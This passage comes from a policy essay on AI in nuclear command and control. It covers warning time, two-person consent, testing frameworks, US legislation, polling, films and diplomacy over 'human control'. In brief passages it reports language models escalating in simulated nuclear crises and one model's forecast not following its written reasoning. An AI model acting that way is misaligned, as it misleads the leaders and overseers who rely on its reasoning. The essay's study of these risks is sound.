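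A single approval may also cover more than the leader realises. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A" in some future war, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike the individual targets. No American nuclear weapon works like this today. If one ever did, the promise that a human would make the decision would be kept, but machines would make many smaller decisions that followed from it.

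The two sides are closer on education than this dispute suggests. AI Frontiers accepts that AI can mislead leaders through fakes, errors and false confidence, and recommends a concerted effort to teach political and military leaders what AI is really like.

### Seventeen minutes

After the 1977 drill, the Pentagon told Carter that he would have about 17 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles and a little over five if the missiles came from submarines. The planners had chosen land-based missiles for his drill to "give time for dialogue". Even so, if 20 people on the line had each spoken for 30 seconds, they would have used ten of the 17 minutes.

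In the remaining time, a well-taught president might ask which evidence had not passed through the software, but could not check the answer, order a second analysis or find out what the last update had changed. According to AI Frontiers, the time will probably shrink further, because new hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. Leaders under pressure also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

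Teaching leaders to question an AI system helps in a crisis that lasts for days, but hardly at all if they want to launch before incoming warheads land, because they have too little time. Earlier training can still matter then if it led to a firm decision, such as never to launch on a warning that comes from a single picture merged from several sources. A president who has made that decision does not need to work it out again when a warning arrives, but may have to stick to it while generals say that the country's silo-based missiles are about to be destroyed.

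### Protection that doesn't depend on the leader

Some safeguards would work even if the leader knew nothing about AI. The most direct is to allow more time. A government can plan to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before it strikes back, but an attack could destroy missile silos, bomber bases and command posts in the meantime. The National Security Archive thinks the generals may have advised Carter against waiting for this reason. AI Frontiers proposes limiting hypersonic missiles, which shorten the time for a decision, rather than using faster AI to gain minutes. Extra time is of little use, however, if everyone relies on the same mistaken summary.

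Another option is to require a second person's consent. After a public exchange about "nuclear buttons" during a crisis over Korea, Burr (2018) described deepening concern that a president could start a nuclear war despite the doubts of top advisers. A second person could stop a reckless leader without knowing anything about AI. Stopping a misled leader would be harder, because both people might have read the same misleading summary, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that the decision was sound.

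A rule requiring a second person's consent to use nuclear weapons works only if that person can be reached. In September 1977 the Pentagon cancelled a rehearsal because the defence secretary could not get all the commanders onto a secure line. At the next one, a duty officer forgot to call President Carter's national security adviser until it was too late. A consent rule would be much more practical for first use, when there is usually time to find people, than for a response to incoming missiles.

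Good design can show users some of the reasons for doubt. It can display each sensor's data separately, label text that a model wrote and keep one source of evidence outside the shared software. Only tests with people can show whether the design works. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard assessment for any AI that might enter the nuclear command system. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents content, using data like those it would process in service, because public tests may not reveal its weaknesses there. They would also attack the system to see how it and its operators react, and observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

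The memo proposes that US Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office carry out these assessments. It also recommends that the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials decide what the nuclear forces need. The council has no member who focuses mainly on AI.

Such tests could include the advisers who would summarise the evidence for a president, but probably not the president. They would show what the president was likely to hear, but not what he would do about it. Each safeguard also means that someone else needs the knowledge instead, often at an earlier date.

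| Safeguard | Who has to understand AI | When they need the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| More time to decide | The leader and advisers, to use the time well | During the crisis |
| A second person's consent | The second person, who also needs separate evidence | During the crisis |
| Better design | Engineers, and the officials who write the requirements | Years before |
| Testing | Evaluators, and those who can reject a system that fails | Before use and after every update |
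| A rule the leader sets in advance | The leader, for as long as it takes to choose the rule | Early in the term |

The safeguards work best together. Testing might reveal that tired advisers overlook a missing radar confirmation. Engineers could then make the screen highlight the gap in red, and the president could decide in advance that the conference will not discuss launching unless there is radar confirmation. In a real alarm, the president would then only have to remember that rule.

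### Teaching Congress

Legislators usually have months rather than minutes to decide, so education can help them more than it can help heads of government. They can require tests, pay for sensors or forbid a use of AI, and they can call witnesses when they don't understand something. But they also have to deal with other subjects, such as taxes, farming and hospitals, in the same week.

Congress has tried several ways of getting technical help. Stanford's AI institute runs a summer course of a few days for congressional staff. TechCongress, a non-profit, places engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices, usually for most of a year. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI, including one on national security, where company heads, researchers and campaigners talked to senators.

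These methods are useful at different times. A summer course can teach an aide about base rates long before there is a bill to apply them to. A fellow in the office can help when someone changes "shall" to "should" in a bill and the office has an hour to object. A forum lets senators hear experts disagree, but if the session is closed, the public cannot judge what they learned. None of the three is specifically about nuclear weapons, so an aide may still need to ask an arms control group how a warning system works.

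Outside groups often bring a proposal as well as an explanation. The memo on testing, for example, came from a six-month, part-time fellowship that helps people turn policy ideas into practice. A ready proposal can save a busy office a lot of work, but the person explaining the problem already has a preferred answer, so a careful aide would ask someone else to criticise it.

### From a proposed ban to a statement of policy

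In 2023, three Democrats and a Republican, among them Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, proposed banning AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress passed a milder measure at the end of 2024 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. Legislators often attach smaller measures to this act because Congress passes one every year. LawAI, a research institute, cites the Nunn-Lugar programme as a nuclear precedent. The programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, began as a proposed amendment to such an act.

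AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the section's short text in full. The section first endorses using AI to protect early-warning networks, improve planning and model how warheads work. It then gives a policy statement on nuclear safeguards, which protects the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

The section prohibits nothing and sets no penalty, although AI Frontiers lists it among laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. The section also mentions only the execution of the president's decisions, whereas the Pentagon's 2022 promise covered actions critical to "informing and executing" them. If an AI summary misled a president into ordering a strike and human crews carried it out, the strike would still satisfy a literal reading of the principle of positive human action.

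Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, says it helped to develop key parts of the section. According to its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode led a coalition of former defence and White House officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts that worked with the armed services committees of both houses. Encode names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as the measure's champions in Congress.

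That is a campaign group's account of its own success. It is plausible, because committees do take text from outsiders, but the idea was already familiar from the 2021 commission's report, the Pentagon's promise and Markey and Lieu's bill. Biden and Xi also agreed on the principle weeks before the act became law. The experts may have helped most by finding words that both committees could accept. Comparing successive drafts with the dates of the coalition's meetings would give a better idea of its influence, but would not show whether the members who voted for the section understood AI any better than before.

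### The stricter draft of 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee returned to the subject in June 2026 with its draft of the next defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

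Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a week later the committee left it out. Members may have understood the issue and decided that the military should keep the option. Education can better inform such a choice, but members still have to make it.

Other parts of the draft would require military AI and autonomous weapons to let people supervise and stop them, keep records of how they selected targets, and pass tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The tests would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds. Legislators can ask how the office would manage with less money even if they don't know how a neural network works.

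The draft was still not law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate had failed to open debate on the committee's bill. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress has to start again.

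The elections of November 2026 also removed some of the people who knew the subject. The House subcommittee that oversees nuclear forces will lose both its Republican chairman and its senior Democrat. Reed, by contrast, is in line to chair the Senate committee. The subcommittee's new leaders will take over in January and have about a month to learn the basics before the president's next budget request, which is due in early February.

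## Informing the public

Pollsters ask American voters about AI and about nuclear weapons, but seldom about AI in nuclear forces.

The closest poll questions are about AI in war generally. In March 2026, Morning Consult asked 2,200 American adults several of these for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems", and 11 per cent disagreed, though a statement worded that way would be hard to disagree with. Asked whether AI weapons should ever "decide on their own when to take a human life", 29 per cent were in favour and 57 per cent against. Confusion may explain some of the difference, because the second question called for a yes or no but offered degrees of agreement.

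Opinions also depend on what other countries do. Gallup found in 2025 that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it. If other nations developed them first, 53 per cent would support it.

Most polls ask people for their views without briefing them first. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 Americans who first read a briefing and the best arguments on both sides. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons convincing, yet 74 per cent ended up in favour of one, down from 81 per cent in 2024. The published results don't include people who skipped the briefing, so they can't show whether reading it changed anyone's mind.

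*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, none of them nuclear, on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". One item was "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes". People in every country gave their lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention", but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

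*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a British experiment in which 800 members of the public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and half that an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the NATO action. Those who read about the AI system put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 percentage points higher. But among 117 members of Parliament who read both versions in 2024, estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly between the two. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in testing. Nobody can test a warning system on real nuclear attacks, however, so the public's greater concern may be justified.

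These are all opinions, and data on what the public knows are much harder to find. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 Americans which countries have nuclear weapons. Three quarters or more identified the United States and Russia, and 67 per cent identified China, but only 35 per cent identified India, 34 per cent Pakistan and 33 per cent France. In the same poll, 72 per cent said they were concerned about Pakistan having nuclear weapons. Many of them evidently either did not know that it already has them or took the question as hypothetical.

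Few people have followed the news about military AI either. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports a poll in which 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran. A survey for ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, found that 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. People who have heard about military AI may still not understand it, and the two-question quiz in the nine-country aircraft experiment remains one of the few tests of what the public knows about AI.

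### From opinion to policy

Public understanding could reduce nuclear risk if voters pressed their representatives for better safeguards. There is decent evidence that politicians respond to such pressure. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. But nobody has shown that people who know more about AI would ask for better safeguards. In the British experiment, self-rated knowledge of AI made no consistent difference to people's reactions, though self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge.

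American voters would also find it hard to express a view on AI by voting. About eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control, according to KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but few think either party handles AI better than the other.

Trust in the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons divides by party. In AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026), 92 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans had little or no trust in those decisions. A teacher who explains the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike may therefore sound partisan before mentioning AI. Opinions can still change with events. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that support in this group fell ten points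 during the crisis.

Treaties are a second route, for which the evidence is historical. In the late 1950s, scientists and parents in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. Alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It is hard to say how much this alarm contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the American and Soviet governments. The treaty banned the tests whose effects the public could see, but testing continued underground, where it no longer contaminated milk. Similarly, the public can easily understand and demand a promise that no machine will launch missiles, but it does not see the software that sorts warning data.

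Public support alone does not produce a treaty. YouGov found in 2025 that 49 per cent of Americans approved of cutting the US nuclear arsenal and 25 per cent disapproved, yet New START expired a few months later. A campaign by non-governmental groups helped persuade 122 states to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

A better-informed public might also be less likely to panic or spread false reports in a crisis, but there is little evidence that this would reduce the risk of war. On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. Many people were terrified, but the panic did not push any government towards war. In a more worrying case in December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated news story about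 an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The false report had reached him directly, without any public panic. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have since reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them.

Fear can also help the side that makes a threat. In the first British experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated system strongly opposed defying Putin's threat, compared with 11 per cent of those who read that he would decide himself. The difference was not significant when Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on the public with milder wording, but members of Parliament were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. A campaign that makes people more afraid of automated launch could make such a system slightly more useful to a government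 that wants to frighten them.

### What the atomic scientists achieved

Scientists who had built the atomic bomb ran the first large campaign to educate the public about it. In late 1945 they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists in 1946 as it widened its aims to include preventing global catastrophes. A group in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Members gave lectures, briefed journalists and lobbied Congress, and their book *One World or None* (1946) sold more than 100,000 copies.

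The scientists wanted civilians to control atomic energy at home and an international body to control it abroad. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 set up a civilian commission. But the act also imposed strict secrecy, which made public education harder. Proposals for international control failed at the United Nations as the Cold War began.

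The campaign did best when Congress was considering a particular bill and the scientists could say what was wrong with it. Its use of fear may have backfired. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that by frightening people, the scientists helped prepare them to accept American nuclear superiority once international control had failed. A frightened public can demand more weapons as easily as fewer, and Gallup's 53 per cent suggests that the same may be true of AI weapons.

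The United Nations took a calmer approach half a century later. At the General Assembly's request, experts from ten countries produced a study on disarmament and non-proliferation education in 2002. They wanted teachers to show people how to think about disarmament rather than what to think, and to give them the knowledge and skills to contribute to it as citizens. The experts made 34 recommendations on areas including schools, universities, the media and training for officials, and encouraged states to report what they had done.

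The UN has published the replies about every two years. Only some states send them, and they mostly list courses, exhibitions and publications. A reader can therefore learn that a government held an essay competition, but not whether the pupils understood nuclear weapons any better or whether the risk of war fell. The study predates modern AI, but its emphasis on critical thinking would suit the subject well, because pupils who learn to ask where a claim comes from can still use that habit long after the software changes.

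### Two films of 1983

In the film *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, a teenager connects his home computer to a military machine that controls the American nuclear arsenal, starts what he thinks is a game, and nearly causes a war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it opened. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber conflict, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

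The inquiry led to a presidential directive on computer security in September 1984. That year, a House committee report on computer crime described the film's portrayal of a home computer dialling into other machines as realistic. The film's documented influence was on rules about hackers. Reagan's question does not seem to have changed how much the nuclear forces relied on automation, which was the film's main subject.

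About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. The film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and what happens to the survivors. Reagan, who had seen it at Camp David in October, wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he resolved to do everything possible to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy.

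In the autumn he saw the film, Reagan also received a sobering briefing on the American war plans, and he later learned that a NATO exercise that November might have alarmed the Soviet leadership. He wrote in his memoirs that the briefing resembled the film in several ways. The film may have helped him to imagine what the planners were describing, but nobody can separate its effect on the arms control treaty he signed in 1987 from the effects of the briefing and the exercise.

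Researchers expected ABC's broadcast of the film to change public opinion, and several teams prepared to study its effects. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed people just before and just after it and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy, results they called "unexpected". Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman made a similar comparison and found that the broadcast affected how much people thought about nuclear war more than which policies they supported. Viewers chose whether to watch, and ABC followed the film with a debate among well-known officials and critics, so these studies could not isolate the film's effect. Even so, if a broadcast that reached 100 million people hardly changed views on arms policy, a short video about AI probably won't change them either.

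### Newer warnings

Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 Netflix film *A House of Dynamite* follows American officials after they detect a single missile heading for Chicago and don't know who launched it. According to AI Frontiers, the film spends 112 minutes on 18 minutes of deliberation. AI has no real part in the plot, but viewers see how missing evidence and lack of time affect a missile attack conference. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo disputing the film's low figure for how often interceptors hit their targets, and much of the public debate then focused on missile defence.

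The Future of Life Institute's short film *Artificial Escalation* (2023) deals directly with AI. In it, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders find that AI in their command systems has sped everything up, leaving them almost no time to understand a crisis before they lose control of it. This scenario is closer to what specialists worry about than one in which a machine deliberately starts a war. No publicly available study appears to show what viewers learned from the film.

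In July 2025, 80 years after the first atomic test, Nobel laureates met nuclear specialists in Chicago. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* describes how Jeffrey Lewis, one of the specialists, stood at an eighth-floor window and pointed out which parts of the skyline a bomb would destroy. The laureates then issued a declaration in which they asked nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of nuclear command, require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and allow more time to judge "the reliability of information received". The last request addresses bad data and the danger of trusting information too quickly, two problems that most appeals leave out.

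Laureates met again in July 2026, near Rome, this time specifically to discuss AI and nuclear war. In a speech published by the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball told them that faster processing could weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the final decision. Such meetings reach journalists and officials more than the general public. Mallory Stewart, a former State Department arms control official, told Angry Planet that people who point out the risks must also appeal to an audience that hopes AI will give it more power.

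### Fear of the wrong machine

KSAT reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, explained his fears about AI by recalling *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". "People relate to that", he said.

AI Frontiers traces stories like this back to *The Invisible Boy*, a 1957 film, and argues that they do harm by drawing money and attention to the prospect of a machine launching missiles, and away from the AI arms race and the ways AI could mislead or rush human leaders. The press can make this worse. The *New York Post* reported Payne's simulated crises under the headline "Bloodthirsty AI models more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". AI Frontiers calls that statement accurate, although Payne's games had no human players. Mother Jones similarly complains that, in conventional war, groups that propose safeguards concentrate on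 fully automated weapons, while armed forces already use software that recommends targets to people.

The surveys fit this objection fairly well. Jungherr and colleagues found that the public was most uneasy about lethal force without a human, and much less concerned about software that suggests targets or options. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no more critical than others of the six military uses taken together. There is also little left to teach about the launch decision itself. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96 per cent of the specialists surveyed said that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Persuading the public of the same thing will not help anyone decide what an AI may do with warning data.

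Still, nobody has shown that films are responsible. Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that films add to the public's fear of automated launch, but did not test this. People may worry most about weapons that kill without human approval because that fear is reasonable. Americans also do not think only of rogue machines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm.

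The events before *WarGames* best answer the objection. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in a 1967 technical paper that outsiders could break into shared computers. The film's writers consulted him. His paper had been available for 16 years, but a president did not ask about the problem until a Hollywood film prompted him to. Vessey could then refer the question to specialists who already understood the problem. A story can lead people to ask about a problem when a technical account alone might go unread, but somebody then needs to have a good answer ready.

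A film's plot can also be instructive. Near the end of *WarGames*, the screens at the American command centre show thousands of Soviet warheads approaching, and the officers are ready to retaliate. The scientist who designed the machine persuades the general that the attack may be a simulation, and the general waits to hear from bases that a real attack would already have destroyed. The scene is a good lesson in checking a warning against evidence from outside the system, though most people probably remember the computer rather than the lesson.

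A small trial could show which lesson viewers take from a film. Researchers could show one group a film about a machine that launches missiles, another a film about an adviser who believes a wrong summary, and a third an unrelated film. A month later, they could ask everyone what a senator should find out before paying for a new AI warning system. If the first group asked only who launches the missiles, that would support the argument in AI Frontiers.

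## Building a common vocabulary among nuclear-armed states

Even if every officer, adviser and voter in one country understood AI, its leaders could still misread a rival. Suppose country A's software wrongly reports that country B's mobile missile launchers are leaving their bases. A's officers have doubts but move some bombers as a precaution. B's staff see the bombers and must work out whether A is preparing an attack or reacting to a mistake. A might then call to explain that the warning came from software and that a human is "in the loop", but this will reassure B only if B knows what A means by that phrase.

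### Five states and one phrase

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. In 2023 the European Leadership Network (ELN), a think tank, compared their views on AI in nuclear decisions. It asked outside specialists to survey the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature and studied American sources itself. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports that all five emphasise human oversight and find fully automated nuclear decisions unacceptable. It was unclear how far they meant the same thing by oversight.

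Britain and France had made commitments similar to the American promise to keep a human in the loop. Chinese officials stressed the human role in using weapons in general but had not said what AI may do in their country's nuclear forces. Russian experts agreed that people should stay central but were still debating how much control that required. Some wanted AI throughout the command structure, and specialists had discussed using it to plan retaliation and perhaps to transmit launch orders semi-automatically.

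The five states also want different things from AI. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so Saltini expects it to value AI that detects an attack and helps its forces survive one. Russia is especially concerned with keeping its command system working after an attack. Chinese and Russian officers who both endorse human oversight may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

Saltini had far more American material than Chinese or Russian, so some of these differences may only reflect how much each government publishes. But rival governments without better intelligence have a similar problem, and they may assume the worst about what they don't know.

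### The same promise in three countries

Suppose three countries use AI to find mobile launchers that their nuclear forces might have to strike. Each tells the others that it keeps a human in the loop. All three are telling the truth, because a person must act before the software's output has any effect.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Marks possible launchers on satellite images | Merges all the intelligence and lists 60 launchers | Finds launchers during a war and assigns weapons to them |
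| Who is in the loop | An analyst | An analyst | The head of government |
| What this person sees | The images and separate intelligence reports | Names and confidence scores | An outline of the attack option |
| Time available | An hour for each target | Ten minutes for the whole list | Several minutes, before the attack starts |
| What this person can refuse | Any target, after checking it | Any target, but with no means of checking it | The whole option, but no single target |

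Suppose the software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher. A's analyst sees logs sticking out from under the cover and rejects the target. B's analyst has ten seconds for each entry and sees "launcher, 94 per cent". She is free to reject it but has no reason to. C's leader approved the attack before the lorry appeared and never hears about it.

Specialists might disagree about whether C has broken its promise. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the initial decision to use nuclear weapons clearly requires a human, but that people will inevitably delegate some later decisions. He would still rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now.

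If state A assumes that state B's analysts work like its own, it may mistake a sudden move by B's forces for a deliberate decision when the cause was a software error that nobody had time to catch. To avoid this, A would have to ask what B's analysts see, how long they have to decide and what they can refuse.

### Attempts to agree on words

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have written one glossary together. China led the work, and the first edition, published in 2015, defined more than 200 nuclear terms. Because officials negotiated it, it carries more authority than any glossary written by experts. It shows that rivals can agree on definitions, though many of the terms were technical, and treaties and international agencies already had usable wording for them. The 2015 edition came before the current debate about AI and does not settle what human control means.

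Translation causes further trouble because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi Jinping tells Donald Trump that their countries should prevent "safety risks" from AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a version of the same remark from China's state news agency that says "security risks" instead. An American official would associate safety with software failures and security with spies and hackers.

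The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security since 2019, and its American and Chinese experts have produced a glossary of AI terms. Some of these experts are former officials who can pass ideas on to serving ones, but neither government has publicly adopted the definitions.

The Institute for Security and Technology gave its primer to everyone at its April 2025 workshop in Washington, so the American officials there had a common set of definitions at least during the workshop. In it, Mishra and Reiner define 13 technical terms, such as AI agent and context window, but none about human control. Their definition of chain-of-thought reasoning could mislead readers. They write that when a model writes out its steps, its thinking becomes more transparent and verifiable, but in one of Payne's simulated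 crises, Gemini's forecast did not follow from its written reasoning. If several governments adopted this definition, they could all trust a model's written reasoning too much.

The ELN used US State Department funding to bring together experts from all five states, who compared their views in confidential dialogues. At a workshop, analysts, defence practitioners and people from industry took part in two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which they believed an adversary was using AI in or around its nuclear command system. Many preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and data analysis. Younger players were more willing to trust AI, and people tended to accept its advice when it fitted what they already believed. Participants also wanted a separate warning system that did not rely on the same data.

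These are the organisers' impressions of a small group. The project recommended, among other measures, a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into nuclear command systems, but it did not produce an agreement between governments. Saltini suggested that officials should discuss maintaining human control while unofficial experts work out how to guarantee it in practice. There is no public sign that the five governments have adopted the moratorium or that their serving officials have taken part in a similar exercise together.

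### From Lima to the General Assembly

In a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, France, Britain and the United States jointly committed to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*.

China accepted a narrower version when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House wrote that the two leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary included the same point. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked on this for a couple of years. He wouldn't call the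 result an agreement, but he considers it a win in nuclear diplomacy with China to get the same sentence into both sides' accounts of a meeting.

All three countries in the example could sign the Lima sentence, since in each of them a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording is more demanding because it also covers what informs that decision, including a target list, so other governments could ask B what its analyst really controls. Russia has signed neither text. Saltini found no similar Russian statement in early 2025, although experts in Russia agreed that human judgement should remain central.

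In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems, separately from resolution 80/58 on military AI in general. More than 100 states voted for it. None of them was nuclear-armed, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru. The article describes the resolution as a call for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, and reports that the nuclear-armed states objected that its vague language could restrict military development.

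This objection has some merit. If "human control" means that no machine may start a nuclear strike by itself, the United States and China had already accepted it. If it means that people must do every task in nuclear command, it is as unworkable as the slogan "no AI in NC3". But the nuclear-armed states' own promises are also vague, and a government that dislikes the wording can propose a definition.

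The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was another opportunity. It ended without an agreed text and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

The five recognised states also consult each other privately. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. These informal talks began in 2010, are infrequent and have never involved heads of state. France, which chairs the talks, had listed its topics for the year in April. AI was not named in the list, though one topic, "measures to reduce strategic risks", could include it. None of the five states has said what the officials discussed.

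India, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, also told a UN debate that October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

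### The Shenzhen summit

The best chance of bringing Russia in came at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* relays a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese, Russian and American negotiators were discussing a promise to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Russia was warier than China of formal limits on AI. According to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, such limits could reduce Russia's military freedom of action.

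The promise did not appear in the declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued on 19 November (full text: Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. They gave no time frame for the dialogue (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

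Trump and Xi also met separately that day. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In the Chinese account quoted by Rediff, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

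Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers all military decisions, but it is harder to interpret. It implies that software makes decisions and requires only that people be "involved", a standard all three countries in the example could claim to meet. He did not explain which actions count as major. The US government now uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI in general, while many specialists use it for machines far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in an essay three days after the summit. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a promise about SI covers a filter for false missile tracks.

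| Date | Who | What people should control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Working paper |
| November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of a meeting |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command systems | Resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported |
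| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Speech |
| November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | AI not mentioned | Joint declaration |
| November 2026 | China, United States | Military decisions made with AI | Bessent's interview |
| December 2026 | Parties to the ban treaty | Nuclear weapons | Conference declaration |

Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Their officials could use the plan to put the promise in writing and specify which systems it covers.

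### What a government gains from vague words

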